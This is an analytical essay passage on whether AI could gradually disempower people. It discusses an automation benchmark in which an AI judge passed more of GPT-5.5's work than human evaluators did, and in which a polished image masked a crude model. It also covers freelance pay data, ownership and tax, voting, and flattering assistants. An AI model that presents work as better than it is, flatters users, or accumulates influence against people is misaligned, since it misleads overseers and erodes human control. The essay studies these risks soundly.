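Recognizing bad work also takes human effort. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators, and the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while humans had passed only 6.25%. A company that let AI check AI's work would therefore have underestimated how much it needed people.

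The 41.3% automation rate applies to a selection of freelance projects, not to all jobs. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that require talking to people, and work whose success becomes clear only later. The remaining projects cover 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance platform Upwork. They don't include the work of bakers, nurses or soldiers, so we can learn little from the rate about how soon a government could manage without soldiers.

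Evidence about workers is mixed. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of freelance work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets. According to the study's figures, as given in Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), AI-related postings had fixed budgets about 52% higher than comparable postings. Their hourly contracts involved about 41% more hours, but the hourly rates offered were only 1.5% higher.

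So clients who use AI are still hiring people, and for longer, without paying them much more for their time. These are associations, and they can't show how many projects clients never posted because a chatbot did the work. The data on prices and hours also end in April 2026, before the two big jumps in the index.

### Could people keep ownership and votes?

Davidson doubts that these changes would disempower everyone. He accepts that people will stop earning wages, but argues that they will still receive the profits from the businesses they own, which AIs can invest for them. He sees no reason why competition would turn AIs into owners, since a person can let an AI run a business without oversight and still keep the profits. If AIs did earn money, a government could tax it. If AIs received 90% of all income and paid half of it in tax, people would still have 55%.

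This requires a government that keeps enforcing property rights and collecting the tax even when it no longer needs most people's help. Everyone would be in the position of a pensioner, who may go hungry if she loses her pension because she cannot earn a wage instead. *Position* therefore recommends introducing the tax before governments lose their incentive to do so.

It also requires most people to own something. Otherwise, a small number of owners and officials would hold nearly all the power, which Davidson considers much more likely than the disempowerment of everyone. He guesses that if engineers solve technical alignment, total disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Concentrated power would still be bad for people outside the small group, but it is a different danger because humans would remain in control.

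Owners also need real authority over what they own. Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, collects money in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how anyone spends it. (English kings didn't give up that power quietly. One lost his head and another fled the country, so people with formal power may well notice that they are losing it.)

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes corporations that AIs would run and humans would own. It answers the worry about disempowerment partly by arguing that owners don't want an AI to spend the company's money on its own goals. That is true, but an owner still has to find out what the AI is doing. If she checks every decision, she is in the same position as the slower of the two investment firms.

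Votes protect people only if AIs don't outvote them. In one scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), unionized robots join the workforce as legal persons in 2030, and humans become a minority of consumers and then of voters. A country could avoid this by not letting AIs vote, and the three rights that Salib and Goldstein propose don't include voting. But voters also need representatives who understand the bills they vote on. A parliament that relied on AI to draft and explain its bills might not be able to tell which ones to reject, even though it could still reject them.

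### Whose interests would the AIs serve?

AI could also make institutions serve people better. Davidson points out that human decision-makers are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that it might be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to aligned AIs that would do better. Every voter could have an AI to track new laws and explain how they would affect her. Presidents and company heads could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose their power, and he sees little reason for them to stay on the same course if the answer was yes.

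This would work only if ordinary people had AIs nearly as good as the ones governments and large companies use, and wanted honest advice from them. When Davidson tries to make the best case against his own view, he imagines about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones competing for customers. Many customers prefer an assistant that flatters them and plays down distant dangers. Those who insist on the truth use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. He found this story more convincing than he had expected.

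Even a perfectly obedient AI may serve the wrong party. An insurance company will want an AI that serves the company, and may get one that rejects every claim it legally can. Institutions that already care too little about people will use obedient AIs to pursue their other goals more effectively. Protecting people therefore also requires someone to build and fund AIs that represent the public.

Davidson argues that a gradual problem also gives people time. He expects them to understand it better once it begins and to have millions of AIs working on alignment at more than 100 times human speed, so he would leave most of the work until later. Kulveit and colleagues want to start now by measuring how much influence people still have and limiting how much AI systems can acquire. Waiting is sensible if people can easily reverse the early losses of influence, but the hospital example suggests that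 this will get harder every year.

Gradual decline might not be smooth, either. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), gradual scenarios assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. But millions of people who had lost their jobs might vote to ban the systems that replaced them, or stop buying the products whose profits pay for new data centers. The objection to holding society fixed therefore applies to a slow decline as well as a sudden takeover. Such resistance would be most likely to succeed early, while companies still needed customers and governments still needed soldiers.
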